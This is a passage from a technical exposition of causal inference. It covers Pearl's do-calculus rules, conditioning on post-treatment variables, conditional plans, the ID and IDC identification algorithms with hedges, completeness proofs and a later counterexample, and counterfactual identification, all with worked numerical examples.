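Both analysts ask how the scores of applicants with experience z would change with their gender. The first replaces the equation for X and lets experience change too, which gives a + b. The second assumes that the potential outcomes are independent of gender among applicants with equal experience, and so can compare men and women with the same experience, which gives b. If a = 3 and b = −1, the first analyst concludes that being a man raises the score by 2 points, and the second concludes that being a man lowers it by 1 point.

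The value b is also the difference between the two do-expressions, since Rule 2 applies in this model. It measures bias in the scoring itself, while a + b also includes men's advantage in gaining experience. De Lara proves that the two approaches generally agree only if X does not cause Z. De Lara holds that the analysts have defined different potential outcomes and that neither has made an error. But if both mean Pearl's Y_x, the independence assumption is false, because experience is a collider, as skill was.

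### Rule 2 and the danger of adjustment

Rule 2 applies to post-treatment variables as it does to any others, although statisticians often warn against conditioning on them. Pearl discussed this puzzle in his column using the chain X → Y → Z, in which the evidence, Z, is a consequence of the outcome, Y. For example, let X be a drug, Y recovery, and Z whether the patient is back at work. Suppose a trial gives the drug to a random half of 1,600 patients. Of those who get it, 75% recover, compared with 25% of the others. Of the patients who recover, 75% go back to work, compared with 25% of those who don't recover.

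| Drug | Back at work | Patients | Recovered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 500 | 450 | 0.9 |
| Yes | No | 300 | 150 | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 300 | 150 | 0.5 |
| No | No | 500 | 50 | 0.1 |

Because the trial assigned the drug at random, giving it to everyone would produce the same proportions as in the group that received it. Hence

P(y | do(x), z) = P(y, z | do(x)) / P(z | do(x)) = P(y, z | x) / P(z | x) = P(y | x, z),

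which is what Rule 2 gives. If all patients took the drug, 90% of those back at work would have recovered. If none took it, the figure would be 50%.

The difference of 40 percentage points compares different groups of patients, because 62.5% go back to work with the drug and only 37.5% without it. It is therefore not the drug's effect on any one group. Among the 800 patients now back at work, 87.5% would have recovered with the drug and 37.5% without it, assuming the drug never prevents a recovery. The effect on this fixed group is 50 points.

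Blind use of the adjustment formula also goes wrong. Half of all the patients are back at work, so the formula gives

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 with the drug

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30 without it,

instead of the true 0.75 and 0.25. Pearl traces the error to one step of the formula's derivation. The correct sum is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)).

Rule 2 correctly turns the first factor into P(y | x, z). But replacing P(z | do(x)) with P(z) is a mistake, because that is allowed only if the drug doesn't affect who goes back to work. Weighting by P(z | do(x)) gives 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.75 for the drug.

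In the schooling example, blind adjustment for skill would show no effect of schooling. It gives a 52.5% probability of a high salary with or without schooling, although 65% of people would earn a high salary if everyone went to school and 40% would if nobody did. Adjusting for reunion invitations does not distort the estimate, however the formula weights them, because invitations are unrelated to salary among people with the same schooling.

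P(y | do(x), z) can be easier to determine than P(y | do(x)), even when the former isn't the effect on a fixed group. In *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, Shpitser and Pearl (2006) note that conditioning can both help and hinder identification. Suppose unmeasured family wealth affects both schooling (X) and skill (Z), so the graph has an arc X ↔ Z. The effect of schooling on salary (Y) is then not identifiable, but P(y | do(x), z) still equals P(y | z) because conditioning on skill blocks every path from schooling to salary.

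For the opposite case, suppose that X does not affect Y, that X and Y both affect Z, and that X and Z have an unobserved common cause. Then P(y | do(x)) equals P(y), but conditioning on Z opens the path X ↔ Z ← Y, and P(y | do(x), z) is not identifiable. A policy that responds to Z can therefore be harder to evaluate than one that treats everybody alike, as Pearl pointed out in 1994.

### Policies for people as they are now

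Counterfactual probabilities can also be about the future. A school might plan to send every student whose current homework is below a set limit to an after-school programme. The programme affects homework, so homework is a post-treatment variable, but the school selects students by the homework they do now. *Counterfactuals and Their Applications* therefore writes the expected result as the average of Y_{X=1} among students whose actual homework is below the limit.

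The chapter gives a linear model of such a programme, with all quantities in standard deviations. Each unit of time in the programme (X) raises homework (Z) by 0.5 and exam scores (Y) directly by 0.7, and each unit of homework raises scores by 0.4. One more unit of time in the programme therefore raises any student's score by 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.9, even if the student now does little homework. Comparing the do-expressions for students who do the same small amount of homework after the intervention gives only 0.7, because it leaves out the benefit of the extra homework the programme causes.

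Balke and Pearl (1995), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, had recommended the same approach to economists. They complained that analysts often predicted the effect of a policy from past cases with the same value of the policy variable. That works only if past decisions didn't respond to other economic conditions, but governments usually set taxes in response to economic indicators and political pressure. Balke and Pearl instead use their three-step computation, taking what is known before the policy as the evidence. One of their examples is demand for a product when a government controls its price for the first time. The current price remains evidence about the background factors even though the policy is about to change it.

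Unlike a question about the past, this use requires the assumption that the background factors that produced today's evidence will still be in place when the policy takes effect. A student who did little homework because of a broken arm, for instance, may do more next term without any programme. Pearl's 1994 paper left this problem to other work, which added assumptions about which properties persist through an action and which end because of it.

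### Conditional plans

The do-notation cannot mark whether evidence was observed before or after an action. In May 2006 a reader of Pearl's book *Causality* raised this on Pearl's website, in the exchange *Identifying conditional plans*. The book gives a formula for the effect of a policy that sets X to g(z), assuming that X doesn't change Z. The reader asked whether the formula extends to plans with several actions, where an early action can change the observations that guide a later one.

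Pearl agreed that the distinction needs a notation, and said the book's chapter on counterfactuals supplies one. But he argued that plans don't require this notation, because an action doesn't change the observations that led someone to choose it, and the ordinary expression P(y | do(x), z) already covers observations that earlier actions have changed.

His proof introduces counterfactuals and then eliminates them. Let g be the plan, and let Y_g and Z_g be the outcome and the observations if someone follows it. Summing over the possible observations gives

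P(Y_g = y) = Σ_z P(Y_g = y, Z_g = z).

The plan is a fixed rule, so the observations z determine which treatments it prescribes. Call these x_z. A person who shows observations z under the plan receives exactly the treatments x_z. The same observations and outcome would have followed if someone had decided on x_z from the start. We can therefore replace the plan with a fixed intervention in each term of the sum:

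P(Y_g = y) = Σ_z P(y | do(x_z), z) P(z | do(x_z)).

Shpitser and Pearl apply this formula to the case of a doctor who examines a patient, prescribes a treatment, runs more tests for side effects and improvement, and then may prescribe a second treatment. A hospital can evaluate such a plan from its records, without trying it on patients, whenever the graph and the data determine the probabilities in the sum.

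The earlier HIV example can serve as an illustration. At present 30% of patients have a high CD4 count, but 60% would have one if all of them took a first drug. Suppose the plan is to give everyone the first drug and then a second drug only to patients whose count is low. If 80% of those with a high count survive without the second drug, and 50% of those with a low count survive with it, the plan's survival rate is

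0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68.

Weighting by patients' current counts would give 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59, which is wrong because the doctors choose the second treatment after the first has changed the counts. If x₁ and x₂ are the two treatments, the evidence in P(y | do(x₁), do(x₂), z) is Z_{x₁}, the count after the first treatment. The second treatment is given too late to affect that count.

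### Is the do-expression ever the real question?

In the 2015 column, Pearl wrote that when X affects Z, P(y | do(x), z) is "rarely posed as a research question of interest". He suggested this is because it has no immediate causal interpretation, and added that he had never seen it as a target in its own right. He regarded it as a tool for finding other quantities, such as P(y | do(x)) or the effect of a treatment in a new population. In the front-door derivation, for example, P(y | do(x), z) appears halfway through and then drops out.

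His remark is fair for comparisons between values of X. In the schooling example, the difference between P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1), Z = 0) and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0), Z = 0) is zero, and that difference isn't the effect of schooling on any group of people. For a single value of X, however, the expression is useful for predicting the outcome for someone who has received treatment x and now shows z.

Pearl had himself made P(y | do(x), z) a target in earlier work, contrary to the claim that nobody had. The 2006 paper with Shpitser is entirely about when a graph and observational data determine this expression, and Z may be a variable that X affects. The paper's motive partly supports Pearl, because the expression is only one factor in a sum in the formula for a plan. But a doctor who is halfway through the plan no longer needs the sum. Suppose the patient has a low count after taking the first drug,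 and such patients have a 50% chance of survival with the second drug and 30% without it. These two values of P(y | do(x₁), do(x₂), z) are all the doctor needs to choose the second treatment. Comparing them also gives a causal effect on a fixed group, because only the second treatment varies and it can't change the count.

The 2015 column itself contains another example, which concerns studies that lose some of their participants. Let S = 1 mean that a person stays in the study. People who leave may differ from those who stay, so the data may not determine P(y | do(x)). But Pearl points out that it can't be smaller than the share of people who would both stay and have outcome y:

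P(y | do(x)) ≥ P(S = 1 | do(x)) × P(y | do(x), S = 1).

If 95% of the people randomly assigned to a treatment stay in the study, and 60% of those recover, then at least 57% of all patients would recover with the treatment. Pearl notes that estimating this bound requires identifying P(y | do(x), S = 1), even though the treatment may affect whether people stay in the study (S = 1).

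## How far the three rules reach: the proofs of 2006 and the counterexample of 2026

An analyst who can't remove the do-operator from P(y | do(x)) may have overlooked a derivation, or the effect may not be identifiable. In 1995, it was also possible that the rules were too weak to derive every identifiable effect. Pearl wrote that whether they are sufficient "remains an open question". In 2006, two pairs of researchers independently proved that the rules are sufficient when the data give the joint distribution of all the observed variables. In November 2026, another group proved that they are insufficient for at least one other kind of data.

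### The confounded pair

The simplest unidentifiable effect is the effect of X on Y in a graph with an arrow X → Y and an arc X ↔ Y. Pearl called this a bow pattern. In an earlier example, two models with this graph produced the same data, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) was 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) uses a different pair of models, which has the advantage of extending to larger graphs.

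In both models, U is a fair coin with values 0 and 1, and X equals U. In the first model, Y is 1 if X and U differ and 0 if they agree. In the second, Y is always 0. Without an intervention, X and U agree, so Y is 0 in both models. If someone sets X to 1, X and U differ half the time. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is then 0.5 in the first model and 0 in the second.

The definition of identifiability requires every combination of observed values to have a positive probability, and here Y = 1 never occurs in the data. We can fix this by adding a separate coin flip that overrides the equation for Y half the time and sets Y to 1. Both models then produce Y = 1 in half of all cases, whatever X is, but the probability of Y = 1 after do(X = 1) is 0.75 in one model and 0.5 in the other, so no formula based on the data could give both numbers.

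Measuring more variables doesn't always help. In the earlier trial where some patients disobeyed their assignment, the assignment is an instrument. An instrument is a variable Z that affects X and has no other connection to Y. Even with this instrument, the effect of X on Y isn't identifiable. In a linear model, Y = bX + U, an instrument does determine the effect. If raising Z by one unit raises X by 2 and Y by 1, then b is 0.5. The results of 2006 concern what follows from the graph alone, without assumptions such as linearity.

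### Splitting the graph into c-components

The proofs build on work that Jin Tian, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles, did with Pearl in 2002. Tian and Pearl divided the observed variables into c-components, the maximal sets of variables linked by two-headed arcs. A variable with no such arc is a c-component by itself. In the smoking example, where the graph is X → Z → Y with an arc X ↔ Y, the c-components are {X, Y} (smoking and cancer) and {Z} (tar).

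For a set of variables S, let Q[S] be the probability that S takes the values s if someone sets all the other observed variables. Tian and Pearl showed that the joint distribution is the product of the Qs of the c-components. For smoking, this means

P(x, z, y) = Q[X, Y] × Q[Z] = P(x, y | do(z)) × P(z | do(x), do(y)).

This is because different c-components depend on different background factors, which are independent of one another. A person has the values x, z and y exactly when tar would be z if smoking and cancer were set to x and y, and smoking and cancer would be x and y if tar were set to z. These two conditions are therefore independent, so their probabilities multiply.

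The data also determine each Q separately. Put the variables in an order in which causes come before effects, and write the joint distribution with the chain rule, here as P(x) P(z | x) P(y | x, z). Then Q[S] is the product of the factors that belong to the variables in S:

Q[Z] = P(z | x)

Q[X, Y] = P(x) P(y | x, z).

In the invented population of 1,000 people, half smoke. Among people with tar, 80% of the smokers and 30% of the non-smokers have cancer. If everyone had tar, 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the population would therefore be smokers with cancer, and 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% would be non-smokers with cancer.

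Tian and Pearl's other tool is summation. If some variables in a set don't affect the others, summing the set's Q over them gives the Q of the others. Once someone has set the tar, smoking no longer affects cancer, so Q[Y] is the sum of Q[X, Y] over x, or 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55. This is the same probability of cancer after do(Z = 1) that was derived earlier from the three rules.

With these tools, Tian and Pearl found a simple test for the effect of a single variable X on all the other variables together. The effect is identifiable if and only if no path made only of two-headed arcs connects X to one of its children. In the smoking graph, the only child of X is Z, which has no two-headed arcs, so the effect is identifiable. In a bow, a two-headed arc connects X directly to its child, so the effect is not identifiable.

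### The ID algorithm

The test doesn't settle every case. The effect on Y alone may be identifiable even if the effect on all variables together isn't, and an intervention may set several variables. Tian wrote a more general algorithm in 2002, which Shpitser and Pearl simplified and named ID. It takes a graph, the distribution of its observed variables and the effect P(y | do(x)), and goes through these steps:

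1. If no variable is being set, sum the distribution over everything except Y and stop.
2. Drop all variables that aren't ancestors of Y, and start again with the smaller graph.
3. If some variable would have no effect on Y once X is set, add it to the variables being set, and start again. Its value makes no difference.
4. Remove X from the graph and find the c-components of what remains. If there are several, find the Q of each by running the algorithm on it separately. Multiply the results and sum over the variables other than X and Y.
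5. If only one c-component S remains, check the graph with X put back. If the whole graph is now a single c-component, report failure.
6. If S is also a c-component of the graph with X put back, compute Q[S] from the chain rule, sum over the variables other than Y and stop.
7. Otherwise S is part of a larger c-component that contains some of X. Keep only that c-component and its Q, hold the other variables fixed, and start again.

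For the effect of smoking on cancer, steps 1 to 3 change nothing. Step 4 removes smoking, which leaves tar and cancer as separate c-components, so the effect is the sum over z of Q[Z] × Q[Y].

To find Q[Z], the algorithm drops cancer in step 2, since cancer isn't an ancestor of tar, and gets P(z | x) in step 6. To find Q[Y], it reaches step 7, because cancer belongs to the larger c-component {X, Y}. It keeps smoking and cancer, with the distribution P(x) P(y | x, z). Smoking is no longer an ancestor of cancer in this smaller graph, so step 2 sums over it. Combining Q[Z] and Q[Y] gives the front-door formula. The analyst doesn't have to think of replacing an observation with an action, as Pearl's derivation required.

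*When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) describes a newer version that fixes the variables outside a c-component one at a time. It can fix a variable if no descendant of that variable is linked to it by a path of two-headed arcs. To find Q[Y], it can't start with smoking, because cancer is a descendant of smoking and is linked to it by a two-headed arc. It can fix tar first, after which cancer is no longer a descendant of smoking, and then fix smoking. Fixing a variable only removes arrows, so it never prevents the algorithm from fixing another one later. The algorithm therefore never has to try a different order, which keeps it fast even on large graphs.

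### Hedges

For the bow, ID fails at step 5 because removing X leaves {Y}, but the whole graph is one c-component. To prove that the algorithm is complete, Shpitser and Pearl had to show that whenever it fails at this step, two models fit the data but disagree about the effect, as with the bow.

The failure can also occur without a bow. Pearl's 1995 paper has an example in which the effects of X on two variables are identifiable separately but not jointly. The graph has an arrow X → Y₁ and arcs X ↔ Y₂ and Y₁ ↔ Y₂. U₁ and U₂ are fair coins that stand for the two hidden causes, and X = U₁ in both models.

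- In the first model, Y₁ is 1 if X and U₂ differ, and Y₂ is 1 if U₁ and U₂ differ.
- In the second model, Y₁ and Y₂ both equal U₂.

Without an intervention, X equals U₁, so Y₁ and Y₂ are always equal in the first model, as they are in the second. In both models their common value is 0 or 1 with equal probability and is independent of X. If someone sets X to 0, Y₁ and Y₂ agree only half the time in the first model but still always agree in the second. Each still equals 1 with probability 1/2 in both models, so the models differ only in the joint distribution of Y₁ and Y₂. As with the bow, adding small random errors makes every combination of values possible.

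Shpitser and Pearl call the pattern behind such cases a hedge. It consists of a set of variables F and a smaller set F′ inside it, with these properties:

- F contains at least one of the variables being set, and F′ contains none of them.
- Two-headed arcs link all the members of F together, and likewise all the members of F′.
- Following arrows forward within either set leads to the same final variables, called roots. (Each member keeps at most one arrow to another member, and the rest are ignored.)
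- The roots belong to Y or affect Y along paths that don't pass through X.

In the bow, F is {X, Y} and F′ is {Y}. In the example with two outcomes, F is {X, Y₁, Y₂} and F′ is {Y₁, Y₂}. The name comes from picturing F as F′ with extra branches, which the intervention trims.

The coin models work for any hedge. In the first model, each variable in F is 1 if an odd number of its causes equal 1. In the second, the variables in F′ ignore all causes outside F′. Each hidden coin that affects the roots does so by two routes, so its contributions cancel, and the number of roots equal to 1 is always even in both models. In the first model, setting X cuts one of the two routes for at least one coin, so the number of roots equal to 1 is odd half the time. In the second model, the number is still always even.

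Whenever ID fails at step 5, the current graph and the c-component S contain a hedge. The two models built on that hedge show that the effect isn't identifiable, so ID succeeds for every identifiable effect.

### A correction in 2023

In a 2006 paper, Shpitser and Pearl also gave a corollary for deciding whether an effect is identifiable by inspecting the graph. According to the corollary, P(y | do(x)) is identifiable if and only if there is no hedge for the effect of any part of X on any part of Y. They repeated this in 2008 as the "hedge criterion". Shpitser reported in 2023 that the criterion is wrong and credited Ema Perkovic with pointing out a counterexample to him.

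The counterexample has two treatments, X₁ and X₂, another variable W and an outcome Y. One graph that works has the arrows W → X₁ → Y and X₂ → Y, and the arcs X₂ ↔ W and W ↔ Y. The effect of X₂ alone isn't identifiable, because {X₂, W, Y} and {W, Y} form a hedge. According to the corollary, the joint effect of X₁ and X₂ shouldn't be identifiable either.

But it is. Once someone sets X₁, W no longer affects Y, and the only back-door path from X₂ to Y is blocked because W is a collider on it. Rule 2 then turns do(x₂) into an observation:

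P(y | do(x₁), do(x₂)) = P(y | do(x₁), x₂) = P(y, x₂ | do(x₁)) / P(x₂ | do(x₁)).

Adjusting for W gives both the numerator and the denominator:

P(y | do(x₁), do(x₂)) = Σ_w P(y, x₂ | x₁, w) P(w) / Σ_w P(x₂ | x₁, w) P(w).

So intervening on more variables can make an effect easier to identify. The corollary was wrong because it counted hedges for interventions on only part of X. In the corrected version, an effect is unidentifiable if and only if there is a hedge for the effect of setting all of X. The error doesn't affect the ID algorithm, which is correct and complete. But Shpitser and Pearl's graphical criterion for conditional effects used the same wording about parts of the intervention, so it fails on this example too.

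### Translating the algorithms into rules

Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta, computer scientists at the University of South Carolina, proved in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* that Pearl's three rules are complete. They had already proved that an algorithm based on Tian and Pearl's work finds every identifiable effect, but they still had to show that the rules can reproduce each of its steps. Apart from ordinary probability, the algorithm uses only the two tools described above, summation and the split into c-components, so it was enough to derive these from the rules.

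For summation, take the step from Q[X, Y] to Q[Y] in the smoking example:

Σ_x P(x, y | do(z)) = P(y | do(z)) = P(y | do(x), do(z)).

The first equality follows from ordinary probability. The second follows from Rule 3, which allows the analyst to add do(x) because smoking can't affect cancer once the tar is set. The general proof is the same, but with sets of variables instead of single ones.

The split into c-components takes more steps. For the smoking example, start from the chain rule, P(x) P(z | x) P(y | x, z), and rewrite each factor:

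- P(x) = P(x | do(z)) by Rule 3, because tar doesn't affect smoking.
- P(z | x) = P(z | do(x)) by Rule 2, and this equals P(z | do(x), do(y)) by Rule 3, because cancer doesn't affect tar.
- P(y | x, z) = P(y | x, do(z)) by Rule 2, because smoking blocks the back-door path from tar to cancer.

The product of the factors for x and y is P(x, y | do(z)), which is Q[X, Y], and the remaining factor is Q[Z]. Huang and Valtorta prove the general case by adding variables one at a time, causes before effects, and showing that Rules 2 and 3 extend the split to each new variable.

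The algorithm therefore finds a formula for any identifiable effect, and each of its steps translates into applications of the three rules. Shpitser and Pearl reached the same conclusion by translating the steps of ID. An analyst no longer has to search for a derivation. If ID fails, no derivation exists, and the analyst needs better data or stronger assumptions. Huang and Valtorta didn't claim that researchers would find their method's derivations easy to understand.

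### Conditional effects

Shpitser and Pearl extended the result to P(y | do(x), z). If ID succeeds on P(y, z | do(x)), dividing by P(z | do(x)) gives this probability. But the ratio can be identifiable even if the numerator and denominator aren't.

This happens in the earlier schooling example with unmeasured family wealth. Schooling (X) and skill (Z) form a bow, so neither P(y, z | do(x)) nor P(z | do(x)) is identifiable. However, P(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | z).

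Shpitser and Pearl's algorithm for conditional effects, IDC, therefore first turns evidence variables into actions wherever Rule 2 allows. In this example no back-door path connects skill and salary, so P(y | do(x), z) becomes P(y | do(x), do(z)). No evidence is left, and ID finds the answer.

If some evidence W can't be turned into an action, IDC runs ID on the joint effect on Y and W, and then divides the result by its sum over y. Shpitser and Pearl proved that turning one evidence variable into an action never prevents the algorithm from doing the same to another, so the order makes no difference. They also proved that once no more evidence can be turned into actions, the conditional effect is identifiable if and only if the joint effect is. The difficult part was to show that the conditional effect can't be identifiable if the joint effect isn't. Each remaining evidence variable has an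 open back-door path to Y, and they used these paths to build two models that give the same distribution of the data but different conditional effects.

In the earlier example where conditioning on Z prevents identification (X → Z ← Y with an arc X ↔ Z), the arrow Y → Z is a back-door path from Z to Y, so Rule 2 doesn't apply. IDC then needs P(y, z | do(x)), which isn't identifiable because X and Z form a bow, and it correctly reports failure. Shpitser and Pearl found a graph in which Tian's 2004 algorithm for conditional effects returned a formula for an effect that isn't identifiable.

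Every step of IDC is an application of the rules or a call to ID, so the three rules are complete for conditional effects as well. An example of a conditional effect is how smoking affects cancer in a particular age group. How smoking would affect people who are in fact non-smokers is a counterfactual question and needs other algorithms.

### A definition of completeness

Later researchers extended these results to data from experiments. In one version of the problem, each experiment sets some variables and records all the others. They again found a complete algorithm, translated it into rules, and concluded that the rules were complete.

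Kivva and colleagues saw a limitation in this approach. Without a complete algorithm for a problem, nobody could say whether the rules were complete for it, and nobody had formally defined what completeness means in general. Their definition has two parts:

- An effect is do-identifiable if some sequence of the three rules and standard probability steps turns it into an expression that contains only the available distributions.
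- The do-calculus is complete for a type of problem if every identifiable effect in it is do-identifiable.

The analyst may also rearrange the expression with ordinary arithmetic, such as taking out a common factor, but may not bring in new quantities from outside it. An effect is identifiable but not do-identifiable when the data determine its value and no permitted sequence of steps leads to a formula for it. Kivva and colleagues compare this with fifth-degree equations, which have solutions but no general formula for them in terms of roots.

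They first checked that their definition agrees with the older results for effects computed from the full observational distribution, for effects computed from experiments that record every variable they don't set, and for conditional effects computed from such experiments. They then removed the requirement that each data set cover all the variables. In what they call universal identifiability, the data can be any collection of distributions P(a | do(b)), including ones that leave out some variables.

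### Three surveys and a missing table

The counterexample uses the graph W ← X ← U → Z → T, in which only U is unobserved. The data consist of three separate tables, P(X, Z), P(X, T) and P(Z, W), and the question is whether they determine P(W, T).

Suppose U is a pupil's home background, which influences whether the pupil likes reading (X) and likes maths (Z). Liking reading affects the English mark (W), liking maths affects the maths mark (T), and the marks have no other connection. X, Z, W and T are each 1 for yes or a high mark, and −1 for no or a low mark. One survey asked pupils whether they like reading and whether they like maths. Another recorded their maths mark and whether they like reading, and a third recorded their English mark and whether they like maths. How many pupils have high marks in both subjects?

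| Survey | Both 1 | First 1, second −1 | First −1, second 1 | Both −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes reading (X), likes maths (Z) | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| Likes reading (X), maths mark (T) | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.275 |
| Likes maths (Z), English mark (W) | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.275 |

The marks are independent among pupils who have the same attitude to reading, so

P(w, t) = Σ_x P(w | x) P(x, t).

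The second survey gives P(x, t), but no survey recorded the English mark together with liking reading, so P(w | x) is missing. The third survey does say something about it, because the English mark depends on liking maths only through liking reading:

P(z, w) = Σ_x P(w | x) P(x, z).

For a high English mark, let p be its probability among pupils who like reading and q its probability among the others. The equation for pupils who like maths, and then the one for pupils who don't, are

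0.3p + 0.2q = 0.275

0.2p + 0.3q = 0.225.

The solution is p = 0.75 and q = 0.25. The share of pupils with two high marks is therefore 0.75 × 0.275 + 0.25 × 0.225 = 0.2625.

The equations don't always have a single solution. If liking reading and liking maths were independent, with half the pupils liking each, every entry in the three tables would be 0.25. Both equations would then reduce to p + q = 1, which has many solutions. Kivva and colleagues prove that P(W | X), P(T | Z) and the joint distribution of all four variables are not identifiable. But the answer to the original question would still be unique in this example, because 0.25p + 0.25q = 0.25 for every solution.

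They prove with matrices that this always happens. Choose values w and t, and let

- C be the matrix of the probabilities P(x, z), with a row for each x and a column for each z;
- **b** be the list of the unknown probabilities P(w | x), and **a** the list of the unknown P(t | z);
- **d** be the list of the known P(z, w), and **e** the list of the known P(x, t).

The graph implies that **d** = Cᵀ**b**, **e** = C**a** and P(w, t) = **e**ᵀ**b**, where ᵀ exchanges rows and columns. Suppose two models give the same three tables, with unknowns **a**₁, **b**₁ in one and **a**₂, **b**₂ in the other. Then

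**e**ᵀ**b**₁ = **a**₁ᵀCᵀ**b**₁ = **a**₁ᵀ**d** = **a**₁ᵀCᵀ**b**₂ = **e**ᵀ**b**₂.

The two ends are P(w, t) in the two models, so P(w, t) is the same in both and P(W, T) is identifiable. Multiplying any solution **b** of the equations by **e** gives its value.

### Why no single formula works

A derivation in the do-calculus depends on the graph and on which tables are available, but not on the numbers in the tables. For variables with two values, it uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so it produces a single formula that is a ratio of two polynomials in the known probabilities. This formula must be defined and correct for every model with positive probabilities. Kivva and colleagues prove that no such formula exists for P(W, T).

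They use a family of models with three parameters, in which

P(x, z) = (1 + cxz)/4

P(x, t) = (1 + cbxt)/4

P(z, w) = (1 + cazw)/4

P(w, t) = (1 + cabwt)/4.

The number c measures how strongly X and Z are related, a measures how strongly W depends on X, and b measures how strongly T depends on Z. In the survey example, c = 0.2 and a = b = 0.5, so P(W = 1, T = 1) = (1 + 0.05)/4 = 0.2625, as before.

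The tables give c and the products ca and cb, but the answer requires cab. If c isn't zero, cab equals (ca)(cb)/c, which here is 0.1 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.05. If c is zero, this expression becomes 0/0, although the correct answer is 1/4.

Could a more complicated formula avoid dividing by zero? Suppose one did, with the ratio R₁/R₂ for P(W = 1, T = 1), where R₁ and R₂ are polynomials in c, ca and cb. Write α for ca and β for cb. For every model with a positive c, the formula must satisfy

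αβR₂ = c(4R₁ − R₂).

These models cover a whole region of values of c, α and β. Two polynomials that agree throughout such a region are identical, so the equation must also hold when c = 0. The right side is then zero, so αβR₂ is zero for all α and β, and R₂ must be zero too. So the formula still divides by zero in the models where X and Z are independent, even though it was supposed to work there.

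For two-valued variables, a formula with two cases solves the problem. If X and Z are related, the formula comes from solving the equations for p and q. If X and Z are independent, so are W and T, and P(w, t) = P(w) P(t). But in a do-calculus derivation, the choice of formula can't depend on the data.

The missing step is algebra rather than causal reasoning. The three rules supply the independence relations that lead to the equations, but they provide no way to solve simultaneous equations for an unknown that may have many values. Neither the data nor the question in this example involves an intervention, which the definition allows because the set of intervened variables can be empty.

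The counterexample also depends on the data arriving in separate tables. If one survey had recorded all four variables, P(W, T) would be a sum over the other two. The theorems of 2006 assume a single data set covering all the observed variables, so they still hold, and an analyst with such data can rely on the three rules. Nobody has yet found an algorithm that identifies every identifiable effect from arbitrary collections of partial tables. Kivva and colleagues suggest that the search has gone on so long because researchers relied on the do-calculus.

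## When counterfactual probabilities can be computed from data, 2007–2026

The 2006 algorithms test whether P(y | do(x), z) can be computed from a graph and observational data. They don't cover questions such as how smoking affects people who smoke. Answering that requires P(Y_x = y | x′), the probability that people whose treatment is x′ would have outcome y under a different treatment x. No do-expression is equivalent to this probability. In P(y | do(x), x′), the intervention sets X to x, so X = x′ has probability zero.

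### The effect of treatment on the treated

If X has only two values, x and x′, we can find P(Y_x = y | x′) by combining an experiment with a survey. Everyone has either x or x′, so

P(Y_x = y) = P(Y_x = y, X = x) + P(Y_x = y, X = x′).

The left side is P(y | do(x)). People who already have x would have the same outcome if an experimenter assigned it, so by consistency the first term on the right is P(x, y). Subtracting it and dividing by P(x′) gives

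P(Y_x = y | x′) = [P(y | do(x)) − P(x, y)] / P(x′).

In the invented population of 1,000 people, half smoke, and 280 would get cancer if nobody smoked. The 500 non-smokers have 60 cases, which wouldn't change, so the other 220 would occur among the 500 smokers. Their cancer rate without smoking would be (0.28 − 0.06)/0.5 = 0.44.

The smokers' actual rate is 0.76, so smoking raises it by 32 percentage points. This difference, called the effect of treatment on the treated, is larger than the average effect of 24 points because tar does more harm to smokers, who carry the gene. By the same formula, the non-smokers' rate would rise from 0.12 to 0.28 if they smoked, an increase of only 16 points.

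These figures also explain the 64-percentage-point gap between the cancer rates of smokers and non-smokers. Half of it is the effect of smoking on smokers. The other half would remain if nobody smoked, because the people who now smoke would still have a rate of 0.44, compared with 0.12 for non-smokers.

The formula doesn't work if X has more than two values. Suppose that 250 of the 500 smokers smoke heavily and 250 lightly. The subtraction still gives the total number of cases the two groups would have had if none of them had smoked, which is 220, but not how many would have been in each group. The heavy smokers' rate if they had not smoked could be anything from 0 to 88%.

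### Counterfactual graphs and the ID* algorithm

In 2007 Shpitser and Pearl presented a method for counterfactual probabilities in general. It assumes that the analyst knows the results of every possible experiment on the observed variables, and it determines whether those results are enough. It starts with a counterfactual graph, which extends the twin network to any number of supposed worlds:

1. Draw a copy of the causal graph for each world in the query, with all copies sharing the same background factors.
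2. Merge any copies of a variable that must have the same value, for example because no intervention affects that variable.
3. Keep only the variables in the query and their ancestors.

P(Y₀ = 1 | X = 1) is the cancer rate smokers would have had without smoking. X belongs to the actual world and Y₀ to the world without smoking. The graph omits people's actual tar and cancer because they aren't ancestors of X or Y₀. It contains a chain from the imposed value X = 0 through tar Z₀ to cancer Y₀, and an arc connecting Y₀ to people's actual smoking X.

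The algorithm for joint probabilities, ID*, splits this graph into c-components, as ID does. They are {Z₀} and {X, Y₀}, so

P(Y₀ = 1, X = 1) = Σ_z P(z | do(X = 0)) P(X = 1, Y = 1 | do(z)).

Both factors are now ordinary interventional probabilities. If everyone had tar, 40% of the population would be smokers with cancer, and if nobody had tar, 20% would. If nobody smoked, 10% of people would have tar, so the sum is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.22.

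IDC* extends ID* to conditional probabilities, just as IDC extends ID. Here it divides 0.22 by the share of smokers, 0.5, and gets 0.44 again.

Now suppose nobody has measured tar. The graph is then a bow, and {X, Y₀} is the only c-component left. The query requires X to be 1 as a fact about the person but 0 as a cause of their outcome. ID* fails whenever a single c-component contains such a conflict. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2021) calls the corresponding probability "inconsistent".

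The subtraction formula still gives 0.44 here if a trial has shown that 28% of people would get cancer without smoking. ID* doesn't find this formula because it doesn't use the number of values a variable has. It succeeds only if a formula exists that works for any number of values, and the example of light and heavy smokers shows that the bow has no such formula. With data on tar, the method works for any number of smoking levels.

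Because nobody has the results of every possible experiment, Correa and colleagues developed an algorithm that uses whatever observational and experimental data are available. It requires each data set to cover all the observed variables. They proved that this algorithm is complete too.

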